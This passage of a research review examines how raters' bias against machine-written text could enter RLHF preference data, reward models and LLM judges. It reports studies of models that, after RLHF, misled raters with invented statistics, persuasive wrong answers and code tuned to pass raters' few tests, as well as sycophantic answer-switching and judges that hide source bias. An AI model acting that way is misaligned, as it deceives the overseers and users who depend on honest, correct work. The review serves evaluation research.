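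RLHF can make raters accept wrong answers more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid experienced readers and programmers to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and another on general chatbot preferences.

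| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become more convincing but barely more accurate. They invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and produced programs that passed the few tests a rater had time to write. The developers had not asked for any of this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

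Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how often raters rejected correct outputs. With the general reward model, approvals rose by 9.4 points and mistaken verdicts by 7.4. If the model's accuracy had stayed the same, raters would have accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 1 fewer correct one. For programs, false rejections would have stayed level. With the task-specific reward model, false rejections would have risen by about 5 per 100, so raters were getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just becoming more lenient.

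Wen and colleagues used tight time limits and models with about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. But later work also finds that people miss errors that take knowledge to spot. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits but only 31 percent of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. Persuading such raters to trust the AI more would lead them to reject fewer correct answers, but also to accept more errors of the kind they already miss.

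## How the bias gets into preference data and reward models

Whether the AI penalty reaches a reward model depends largely on which responses developers ask raters to compare. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why, once it has an extra term for the rater's suspicions:

log-odds of choosing A = (q_A − q_B) − b · (m_A − m_B)

The log-odds of a probability P are the logarithm of P / (1 − P), and the sigmoid function converts them back to P. q is a response's quality in points, as the rater would judge it without considering who or what wrote it. m is the rater's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the response, and b is the AI penalty when the rater is certain a machine wrote it.

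### When the penalty cancels

If a rater is equally sure that each response is machine-written, m_A equals m_B and the last term is zero, however large b is. This is usually the case, since both responses normally come from the model being trained.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make a similar argument about language models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They divide the possible responses to a prompt into those that endorse the user's false belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing response and a correcting one can make the reward model favor one group over the other. By the same reasoning, a reward model can learn an AI penalty only from pairs in which the rater suspects one response more than the other of being machine-written. If raters disliked all responses equally, the reward model's scores would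 not change.

The cancellation assumes that the penalty is a fixed deduction. A rater who expects machines to make mistakes will deduct more when an answer is hard to check. Suppose two machine-written answers both deserve 7 out of 10, and the rater expects 5 from machines. In Antoniou's model, if that expectation has a weight of 0.5 for a dense proof and 0.1 for a short one, the dense proof gets 6 and the short one 6.8. The rater distrusts both equally but ends up preferring the one that is easier to check. A developer might welcome that preference, but not if it penalizes correct answers to hard questions.

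### How large the penalty might be

The label experiments give rough values for b, which corresponds to the advantage of a human label over a machine label. It was about 0.28 points in Haverals and Martin's literary-style experiment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.37. In Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task, it was about 0.69 overall and ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 across the three language models.

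These figures assume that raters fully believed the labels. If the labels in the rephrasing task raised raters' confidence that a machine wrote the text only from 20 to 80 percent, the true b would be 0.69 / 0.6, or about 1.15.

The table shows how often raters with such penalties would choose the better response in a pair if it leads by 0.5 points but seems more likely than the other to be machine-written.

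| Gap in m between the two responses | No penalty | b = 0.28 | b = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 1 | 62% | 55% | 45% |

In the bottom row, a rater compares a machine's response with a person's and is certain which is which. The larger penalty then makes the worse response win most of the time. With a gap of 0.1, neither penalty has much effect. These results are only illustrative, because the 0.5-point lead is arbitrary and both values of b come from online participants reading explicit labels, not from professional raters. The smaller value agrees better with the other experiments on labeled text.

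### Human-written responses in the data

The gap in m can reach 1 only if a developer pairs a person's response with a model's. OpenAI often did this in an early RLHF project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters compared summaries by various models with one another and with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Of the 64,709 judgments used for the final reward models, 28,242 (44 percent) compared a person's summary with a model's.

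Several things probably kept the penalty small in that project. The models were first trained to imitate the Reddit users' own summaries, and the summaries were at most a few dozen words long, so raters had few clues about who wrote them. Quality also seems to have differed more when a person's summary was paired with a model's, so a penalty would have reversed fewer choices. The researchers agreed with one another on about 80 percent of comparisons between a person's summary and one from a model without RLHF, but on only 65 percent of comparisons between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained policy.

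Raters preferred the smaller trained policy's summaries to the human ones 61 percent of the time, so any penalty for machine-written text was too weak to stop the policy from winning most comparisons, though it could have lowered the figure. If raters had recognized every machine-written summary and penalized it by 0.28 points, the policy would have won about 67 percent of the time without the penalty.

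To check whether raters' standards were drifting, Stiennon and colleagues put comparisons between human summaries and a fixed model's summaries into most batches and tracked how often each side won. The rate stayed roughly constant, so raters didn't become noticeably harsher on machine-written summaries as the project went on. But the check couldn't have revealed a penalty that was there from the start, because such a penalty would look like a difference in quality.

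Human-written text can also enter preference data without any developer planning to compare it with machine-written text. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a public dataset in which volunteers both wrote and ranked the assistant's replies. A volunteer who suspected that someone had pasted in a chatbot's answer could have marked that reply down.

Developers can even build the preference for human text into the data themselves, without any prejudiced rater. Lambert describes how they sometimes construct mathematics pairs automatically, using a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. If a developer instead took the chosen responses from people and the rejected ones from a model, the human text would win every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, no finite difference in scores predicts a 100 percent win rate, so training would keep lowering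 the scores of responses with any feature that reliably identified machine-written text until the developer stopped it. The resulting bias could be stronger than any rater's. The human answers might well be better, but no comparison in the data could separate their quality from their authorship.

### Pairs from two different models

Public preference datasets often pair responses from different models, and these responses can differ in how machine-like they sound. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The responses came from 17 models of very different sizes, with two different models in every pair. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part.

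The guidelines for this dataset begin by telling raters that they will see "two responses from different AI models". For a rater who believes this, m is 1 for both responses, so the penalty cancels even if one sounds more human than the other. The rater might still mark down a response for its style, but that isn't an AI penalty if they would mark down a person's writing for the same style.

Without a statement like NVIDIA's, raters may wonder whether a person wrote one of the responses, particularly if they have worked on projects that mixed human and machine text. The rater instructions that Stiennon and colleagues excerpted do not mention authorship in the published portion. The criteria listed there are whether a summary captures the essence of the post, is clear, accurate and concise, serves the same purpose, and is "written in the same style as the original post". The last criterion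 legitimately favors summaries that sound like a Reddit user, but it has the least weight because the criteria are listed in order of importance. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), which also involved summarizing Reddit posts, used almost the same style criterion in its instructions.

In projects like these, it would be hard to tell why a reward model favored human-sounding summaries. Raters might have marked down summaries they suspected were machine-written, or they might have been following the instructions.

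### Quality control and shared attitudes

NVIDIA had three to five raters compare each pair of responses, on a scale from one being much better to the other being much better. It then kept the three judgments that agreed most and threw out pairs on which even those three differed widely. This works well when only one rater in five penalizes a response for sounding machine-written, because that judgment will probably be the outlier. But if four in five do, the filter is likely to discard the judgment of the one rater who was fair.

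High agreement among raters is not evidence that the bias is absent. Raters in the dataset agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Part of that agreement comes from the filtering.

Raters who work for the same company may also pick up the same habits. NVIDIA hired raters through Scale AI for general, scientific and coding prompts, and through a company called Translated for prompts in other languages. Scale's raters mostly favored one response clearly, while Translated's more often gave ratings near the midpoint. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale may train its raters to judge more decisively, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality. If a company's training can affect how firmly raters choose, it could plausibly also affect how they react to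 text that sounds machine-written.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how such clustering affects the statistics. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters would. The correlation makes an average bias harder to estimate but does not change its size.

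### Single scores and rejected pairs

A penalty shared by two responses cancels out only when raters compare them. When raters score one response at a time, each score contains the full penalty. *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, contains 37,120 samples that about 200 American raters scored on several attributes, following guidelines that defined every rating level.

Even so, a uniform deduction can be harmless. If every response loses one point, the reward model's scores all fall by one point, and policy training ignores a constant. The trouble starts when developers use the scores in other ways:

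- A developer might keep only responses that score at least 4 out of 5. With a one-point penalty, responses that deserve a 4 get a 3 and drop out of the training data.
- Different raters might score the two responses that later make up a pair. If only one of them penalizes machine-written text, the penalty stays in the comparison.
- Scores can't go below the bottom of the scale. A bad response and a terrible one may both get a 1, which erases the difference between them.
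- The dataset might contain scores for human-written responses too, and these keep their points.

Many chatbots also let users rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These users know they are talking to a machine, so if they penalized every response equally for being machine-written, the main effect would be more thumbs-down ratings. That would make the product look worse than it is without necessarily changing which responses look best.

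A penalty that raters apply to both responses can also affect the data if raters are allowed to reject both. Raters for the HelpSteer3 dataset could answer "Neither response is valid", and NVIDIA removed a pair if even one rater did so. If each of five raters independently had a 2 percent chance of choosing that option, the developer would lose about 10 percent of the pairs. If distrust of machines doubled that chance to 4 percent, the loss would rise to 18 percent. None of the remaining labels would be wrong, but the missing pairs would probably be concentrated among difficult prompts, where both responses seem doubtful and the reward model most needs examples.

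NVIDIA's guidelines limit this risk because they don't list poor quality as a reason to skip a task. The reasons they do list include personal information in the text, requests for legal advice and questions that require internet access. The risk would be greater if a developer gave raters a plain "both bad" button.

### What developers disclose

The datasets described so far are public and may not resemble those that leading developers use. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's. It is also not known how the developers of the latest models divide the work between human raters and model judges.

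Developers and the companies that supply raters also agree on long instructions covering corner cases and priorities, but few of these become public. Lambert cites OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT as a public example. With so few available, outsiders cannot know how many raters are told that a model wrote both responses, how many have to guess, and how many see human-written responses without knowing it.

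*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the predecessor of HelpSteer3, had raters explain each choice in writing. Only 5.9 percent of the explanations mentioned stylistic factors, which is less than one would expect if raters often chose the response that sounded less like a machine. This is limited evidence, because people don't always know or admit why they prefer a text. A rater who wrote "Response 2 is clearer" could have marked Response 1 down for sounding like a machine.

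### What a reward model can learn

A reward model has no access to m, so it can reproduce the penalty only through features of the text that make raters suspect a machine wrote it. If raters' suspicions were unrelated to the text, they would add random noise, weakening the signal without favoring either response.

In practice, raters' suspicions depend on the text. Suppose raters think there is a 75 percent chance that a machine wrote a response with bullet points and a 25 percent chance for a response without them. With b at 0.69, the bullet points lower the response's score by 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.35 points. The reward model would learn to undervalue bullet points by that amount, and it has no way to learn that raters disliked them as a sign of machine authorship.

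Most datasets would teach the reward model a smaller deduction for bullet points. Suppose that only half of the comparisons that could teach it about bullet points come from raters who are unsure who wrote what, and half from raters who know that a model wrote both responses. The first group chooses an equally good response with bullet points 41 percent of the time, and the second group 50 percent. The reward model fits the average, just under 46 percent, which corresponds to a deduction of 0.17 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same reasoning for stressed raters: if a share f of judgments shifts by δ, the overall preference rate shifts by f · δ, and the reward model learns that shift.

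However, the reward model applies the deduction to every response with bullet points, even during policy training, when the policy writes all the responses. A rater who knew this would have no reason to suspect one response more than another, so the penalty would cancel out, but the reward model still scores responses lower for having bullet points. A small share of mixed or ambiguous pairs can thus affect how the reward model scores text that is entirely machine-written.

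Raters who mark down answers that look machine-written could reject correct ones if the features that make them suspicious are common in correct answers. For example, numbered steps might make a proof look machine-written while also making it easier to follow. If raters reward the proof for its clarity and penalize it for looking machine-written, the reward model learns only the combined effect, and nobody could detect the penalty from its scores.

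### How policy training amplifies the penalty

A deduction of 0.35 points changes a rater's choices only modestly, from 50 percent to 41 percent. It can change a policy's behavior far more. For the training objective given at the start, which rewards high scores and charges a price β for straying from the starting model, the ideal policy has an exact formula:

policy(y | x) ∝ starting model(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

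Taking the ratio of this formula for two responses shows that training multiplies the odds between them by exp(difference in reward / β). If β is 0.1, a deduction of 0.345 points (0.69 × 0.5 before rounding) lowers the odds of the more machine-like of two equally good responses by a factor of exp(3.45), or about 31. If the starting model was equally likely to write either, the trained policy would write the more machine-like one about 3 percent of the time. With the smaller penalty of 0.28, the odds would fall by a factor of 4, and the policy would write it 20 percent of the time.

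Small shifts in the data can therefore matter. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, bias raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 53 percent, which adds 0.12 to its reward lead over the other response. With β at 0.1, that more than triples the odds that the trained model produces this response rather than the other.

The effect depends strongly on β, the weight of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 for their final policies, and at that value a deduction of 0.345 points would in theory lower an output's odds about a thousandfold. Their records also show more drift at a lower β. The KL divergence from the starting model was 1.8 for a small policy trained with β at 0.35 and 18 for one trained at 0.05, though the two policies also had different reward models and starting models. Real training stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so the theoretical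 factors are better read as the direction and potential strength of the pressure than as predictions.

Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way. If the more machine-like response is better by 0.5 points, training with an unbiased reward model would multiply its odds by exp(5), or about 148. The 0.345-point deduction cuts its lead to 0.155, so training multiplies its odds by only 4.7. The policy still moves toward the better response, but much less. It moves toward the worse response only when the deduction is larger than the difference in quality.

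Shapira and colleagues give a condition for groups of responses that also applies to machine-like and human-like text. Under weak optimization, the policy moves toward the group with the higher average reward. If the reward model fits the raters' choices, this is the group with positive average log-odds of winning across all pairs that contain one response from each group. It may not be the group that wins more often. Suppose machine-like responses win 40 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 99 percent of the time in the tenth, perhaps because only they get the code to run. They lose 54 percent of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are slightly positive (about 0.09), so weak optimization would make them more common. Under stronger optimization, a few responses with extremely high scores can determine which group becomes more common.

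The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model writes in a human-sounding way. If it almost never does, training has few such responses to reinforce. Suppose 99 percent of a model's responses sound machine-like and training divides the odds of a machine-like response by 31. The share of machine-like responses falls to about 76 percent, whereas it would fall to 3 percent in a model that started at 50 percent. Since developers often train in several rounds, the next round could start from 76 percent and lower the share further.

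Some developers use the reward model without training the policy. They sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters, so among equally good responses, even a tiny deduction for sounding machine-like would rule a response out if any other response avoided it. If each response had a 50% chance of sounding machine-like and all were otherwise equal, best-of-8 would return a machine-like one only when all eight were, a 1 in 256 chance. In practice responses vary in quality, so a machine-like response can still score highest if it is good enough to outweigh the deduction.

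There is some experimental evidence that a reward model's scores affect behavior, although not for authorship. Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts containing a user's false belief by whether a public reward model gave higher average scores to agreement or to correction. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less common where correction did. If a reward model scores machine-like text too low, the same selection should make that text rarer.

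## What trained reward models and model judges favour

Published results mostly show reward models scoring machine-written text higher than human text. If the models had learned raters' distrust of machines, they should score machine-written text lower than comparable human text, but the published tests could easily miss such a penalty.

### Reward models as detectors

In *ReMoDetect*, a paper on detecting AI writing, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score stories by people and by GPT-4. Nobody had trained it to spot machine-written text, but it scored GPT-4's stories higher so consistently that the score alone worked as a detector, with an AUROC of 92.8 percent.

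AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If two machine texts score 4 and 2, and two human texts score 3 and 1, the machine text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75 percent. A score unrelated to authorship gives 50 percent. If a reward model had learned to mark down machine text, and nothing else led it to favour either kind, its AUROC would be below 50 percent.

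Averaged over stories, news articles and biomedical writing, the same reward model's AUROC for GPT-4's text was 79.0 percent, lower than for stories alone. Three other reward models, built on Gemma and Llama 3, also tended to score machine-written stories higher. Lee and colleagues then trained the OpenAssistant model further to prefer machine text, which raised its average to 97.9 percent. The higher figure is not evidence about raters, because the researchers taught the model that preference.

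### Whether newer reward models do the same

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tried a different kind of score. The ideal policy's formula, given earlier, can be turned around to recover the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(policy(y | x) / starting model(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Any publicly available chat model therefore implies a reward model when paired with its base model, the version that had only learned to predict text and that its developer started from. The implied score is high for text that the later training made more likely. The table compares these implicit reward models with ordinary ones on a benchmark of human and machine text. The ranges cover three tests, which varied the subject, the model that wrote the text, and the method of disguising it.

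| Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Implicit, from a pair of Llama 3.2 models | 97–98% |
| Implicit, from a pair of Gemma 2 models | 85–88% |
| The reward model that ReMoDetect started from | 70–73% |
| GRM, a newer reward model, Gemma 2 version | 51% |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 version | 45–49% |

The implicit scores support the 2024 result less strongly than they appear to, because they are close to circular. Chat models write text that their training made likely, so a score for how much training favored a text will be higher for text written by chat models. That training also includes imitating example answers, which is unrelated to raters' choices.

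The two GRM models are the better test, and they show almost no preference, though the Llama version slightly favours human text. This could be the first sign of a learned penalty for machine text, or it could simply reflect the quality of the writing. The machine texts came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2, and a reward model trained on comparisons between better models may give them low scores.

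A newer study of fiction, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), reports that existing reward models still tend to favour machine-written stories over human ones. It tested reward models on 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Model judges chose most of the preferred stories, and people checked the choices. Several reward models picked the preferred story less than 25 percent of the time, the rate expected from random guessing.

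They then built their own reward model and hit a problem that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. When they paired human stories directly with machine-written ones, training converged quickly but the result was poor. They blame the large gap in quality and the surface differences, which presumably let the model succeed by recognizing the machine's style. For about 10,000 pairs they therefore had machines write both stories and showed only one of the machines how the human author had continued. But about 30,000 more of their 100,000 pairs matched a human story with a machine's deliberately flawed rewrite of it and always marked the human story as better, which could build in a preference for human text even without a biased rater.

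### How a penalty could hide

A high AUROC does not show that raters are free of bias against machine text. Chat models have been trained to score well on their own reward models, and other reward models trained on similar judgments tend to give high scores to similar text. The people who wrote the stories had no such training. Machine text therefore starts with an advantage, and a penalty learned from biased raters might reduce that advantage without removing it.

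An AUROC of 92.8 percent is not enough to tell whether raters' distrust lowered the scores of machine text. Suppose that scores for each kind of text follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Machine text then scores about 2.07 points higher on average. If distrust had already lowered machine text's scores by 0.35 points, as in the earlier bullet-point example, the gap without it would have been 2.42 points and the AUROC about 95.6 percent.

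Some of the advantage comes from style, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored jargon and vague statements more than people did. Some of it may not come from raters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built from, even when the reward models are grouped by training data.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models also inherit values from their base models. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Gemma favoured words like "love", and those built on Llama favoured words like "freedom". The researchers traced the difference to the base models. It appeared even when they trained the reward models on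 identical preference data, and it was hard to remove with more data. A reward model's scores for machine text therefore reflect both raters' choices and the base model's pretraining.

### Model judges without author labels

Model judges also tend to prefer machine-written text when nothing identifies the author. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had language models choose between a person's and a machine's description of the same item. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the final version of that study, in which five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them. On average, the models chose the machine's version 78 percent of the time for consumer products, 61 percent for research papers and 63 percent for films. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging, while human judges chose them 36 percent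 of the time.

The models' preference was not simply for their own text. Żatuchin estimated that a judge chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the judge's general leaning would predict. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may be no self-preference. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) also found that judges shared a preference for machine-written summaries, especially when these had little wording in common with the human ones.

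Model judges may have this preference without detecting that a machine wrote the text. In a pilot test for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models classified short German chat messages as written by a person or an AI. None of them classified more than 16 percent of the machine-written messages as AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages, and they recognized at most 7 and 14 percent of their own, respectively. The messages were a hard case, because the prompts asked for casual writing and many of the messages had been revised to sound less like AI. Still, judges that rarely identify text as machine-written have little occasion to penalize it for that unless a label says an AI wrote it.

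### What happens when judges see labels

Haverals and Martin gave the literary-style test described earlier to 13 language models as well as to people. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4 percent of the time. With correct labels they chose it 29.8 percent of the time, and with swapped labels 64.1 percent. The gap of 34.3 percentage points between correct and swapped labels is two and a half times the gap for people. In Bradley-Terry terms, a human label added about 0.72 points to a passage's score when the models judged it and 0.28 when people did. Each of the 13 models reacted to the labels more strongly than people did on average.

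The original labels named a famous author and GPT-4, so the researchers also tried plainer ones. The gap was about as large with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and it persisted even with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI".

The bias was not caused by GPT-4's writing. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote a version of each of the thirty styles and judged every model's versions against Queneau's. They chose the machine's passage 54.5 percent of the time without labels, 39.9 percent with correct labels and 65.7 percent with swapped labels, a gap of 25.8 points between swapped and correct labels. The gap ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across combinations of judge and author, but all 14 judges favored the human label overall.

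The judges also had to explain their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. One exercise retells the story in a Cockney accent. Queneau's translator spelled out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly used slang such as "geezer". With correct labels, judges praised the translator's spelling as a deep commitment to the accent and chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39. With swapped labels, one judge called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible", another called it a caricature, and the judges chose GPT-4's version 35 times out of 39.

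Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one judge discussed the same two passages under correct and swapped authorship labels. The judge's choice changed in 32.5 percent of the pairs. The researchers used three language models to classify the arguments each explanation relied on. When a judge appealed to rule-following under both sets of labels, the argument supported a different passage 30.1 percent of the time. For arguments about clarity, the figure was only 9.0 percent, perhaps because a passage's difficulty doesn't depend on who wrote it. For each type of argument, between 85 and 97 percent of the reversals favored the passage labeled as human.

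The models favored the human label even when the task had a checkable rule. In the exercise that forbids the letter "e", where people had shown no sign of this bias, the models chose GPT-4's rule-breaking passage 11 times out of 38 when the labels were correct and 23 times out of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. One judge wrongly praised the passage for leaving out the letter.

The judges wrote their explanations to justify choices they had already made, so the explanations don't reveal how the label affected the choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown, but almost never mentioned the source in their explanations. A developer who checks for bias by reading a judge's explanations would probably miss this bias.

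Authorship labels also influence models outside literature. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) had models answer questions from a set of documents and cite their sources. The models were more likely to cite documents labeled as human-written, even when a language model had written them.

### A name in a file name

A much subtler hint about authorship has a much smaller effect. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three recent models score the writing quality of four documents, all of which he had written himself without AI, from 0 to 10. The file name was either a plain "Document.md" or one that added a source, such as "from_Sergey" or "from_ChatGPT". Each model scored each combination of document and file name 152 times, for 10,944 scores in total.

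His main comparison was between the three AI names and a combined group of the plain name and "Sergey". The AI names changed the score by −0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon. The plain name does not label a file as human-written, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave files with that name particularly low scores, which helps explain its positive result. Popov's other comparisons imply that, against "Sergey" alone, the AI names changed the three models' scores by about −0.15, 0 and −0.25 points respectively.

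In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by language models and compared AI names with three human names. This time, all three judges scored texts lower under the AI names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. The effect varied considerably between texts. In the first experiment, AI names lowered the score Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a teaching assignment by 0.15 points and raised the score it gave part of a popular book by 0.23.

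A difference of a tenth of a point can decide a close comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated scores for one file had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points. If it scored two equally good texts once each, and an AI name lowered the score of one by 0.15 points, the other would score higher about 76 percent of the time, excluding ties.

Several differences could explain why the effect was much larger in the literary experiments. Those judges saw both labels side by side, the labels stated the author outright, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. No study has varied these factors separately on the same judges.

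### Where the judges' bias comes from

Haverals and Martin suggest that language models absorbed a human prejudice against artificial creativity during training, partly from the preference data used in RLHF. If so, their results would be evidence that raters' bias persists in the trained models. They did not test this explanation, and their figures make its simplest version unlikely.

Preference data rarely name authors, so a model that learned raters' distrust from them should dislike machine-sounding text even without a label. But judges shown no labels chose the machine's passage about half the time in both experiments, and judges in other studies preferred machine text outright. The judges react to the words "AI-generated" and not to the writing, which is the reverse of what a model could easily learn from raters' choices.

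Preference data might still teach the reaction indirectly. Raters may reward responses that praise human creativity or are modest about what AI can do, and a model could apply that attitude to labeled passages. The reaction would then come from what raters like to hear about AI, rather than from raters penalizing responses for being machine-written.

Pretraining text is another possible source of this bias. It contains many complaints about machine-written prose, so a model trained on it will learn that "AI-generated" often comes before criticism. Text about AI can also affect a model's behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' rate of misaligned behavior from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect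 weakened but persisted after later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise traced language models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

Or the judges may defer to humans. Chat models learn to go along with their users, and they may treat a human label as a hint about which answer the user expects. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* how much later training can increase a model's sensitivity to hints. They gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one 11 times, and the chat version did so about 5,950 times. Three of the other four model families showed a similar contrast, but in Qwen 2.5 the base model switched to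 the suggested answer more often than the chat model.

Deference to humans cannot fully explain how model judges respond to source labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to score lists of story ingredients that language models had picked from a fixed menu, so writing style could not affect the scores. Lists labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labeled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges favored lists labeled as their own. Neither label mentions a human, so the judges were responding to something broader, perhaps any cue about whether a source deserves trust.

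### The comparison that could decide

Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the label experiment on one model at each stage of its training. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the label effect | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Present | Present | Present |
| Learned deference | Weak or absent | May appear | Present |
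| Raters' bias | Weak or absent | Weak or absent | Present |

Base models are hard to use as judges because they don't reliably follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues got around this by reading the probability the model gave to each answer letter, and the same method would work for a choice between passages A and B. Researchers would also need to check that the base model can tell a good passage from a bad one, since a model that chooses at random will seem unbiased. Chat models may also have already influenced the base model. Qwen's developer used them to filter and write some of the pretraining data, which might explain why its base model behaved like a chat model.

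Comparisons between base and chat models give conflicting hints about whether model judges' biases come from pretraining or later training, and none of them varied an author label. Gupta and colleagues' comparisons suggest later training. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both base and chat models scored their own responses too generously, which suggests pretraining.

In the comparison closest to this subject, Laubrock tested how well six base models and their chat versions could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Later training lowered the models' sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average, although they still contained the information needed to answer correctly. For two models, the developers had released a version from each training stage, and in both the drop came from training on example answers, before any preference training. If the label effect arose at the same stage,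 raters' choices would not be its source.

If an effect appeared only after preference training, learned deference or raters' bias could explain it. To distinguish them, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same pairs of human and machine responses. One copy would learn from the choices of raters who saw author labels, and the other from the choices of raters who saw none. If raters' bias is the source, the first copy should react more strongly to labels when it acts as a judge.

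## Testing for the bias in a preference-collection project

None of the label experiments tested people who judge model responses for a living or trained a reward model on the resulting choices. A developer that already has raters could do both. The main difficulty is designing the test, because an AI penalty is easy to confuse with a fair reaction to bad writing or wrong answers.

### What existing designs leave open

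An experiment on false rejections has to vary who wrote each response, which author its label names, and whether the response is correct. Ideally, raters would also compare pairs of responses, as they do in preference work. The closest existing studies each omit at least one of these elements.

| Study | Varies true author | Varies label | Varies correctness | Uses pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
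| Haverals and Martin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Altay and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In Nahar and colleagues' study, people wrote all the comments with some help from AI, so the study can't show whether a machine label does more harm to text that also sounds machine-written.

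*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* varied the true author, but advice to a friend facing a breakup can't be marked correct or incorrect. The label's effect was also not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.038). Still, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label. That drop of about 0.23 standard deviations is close to the average aversion in the meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, so the study may have failed to detect a small penalty for the AI label.

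Altay and Gilardi came closest to the full design. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines, split evenly between true and false and between human-written and ChatGPT-written. In one condition, half the headlines from each source carried an AI label. Across the experiment, the label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points. But participants rated headlines one at a time and usually couldn't check them, and no headline carried a human label.

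### A fully crossed design

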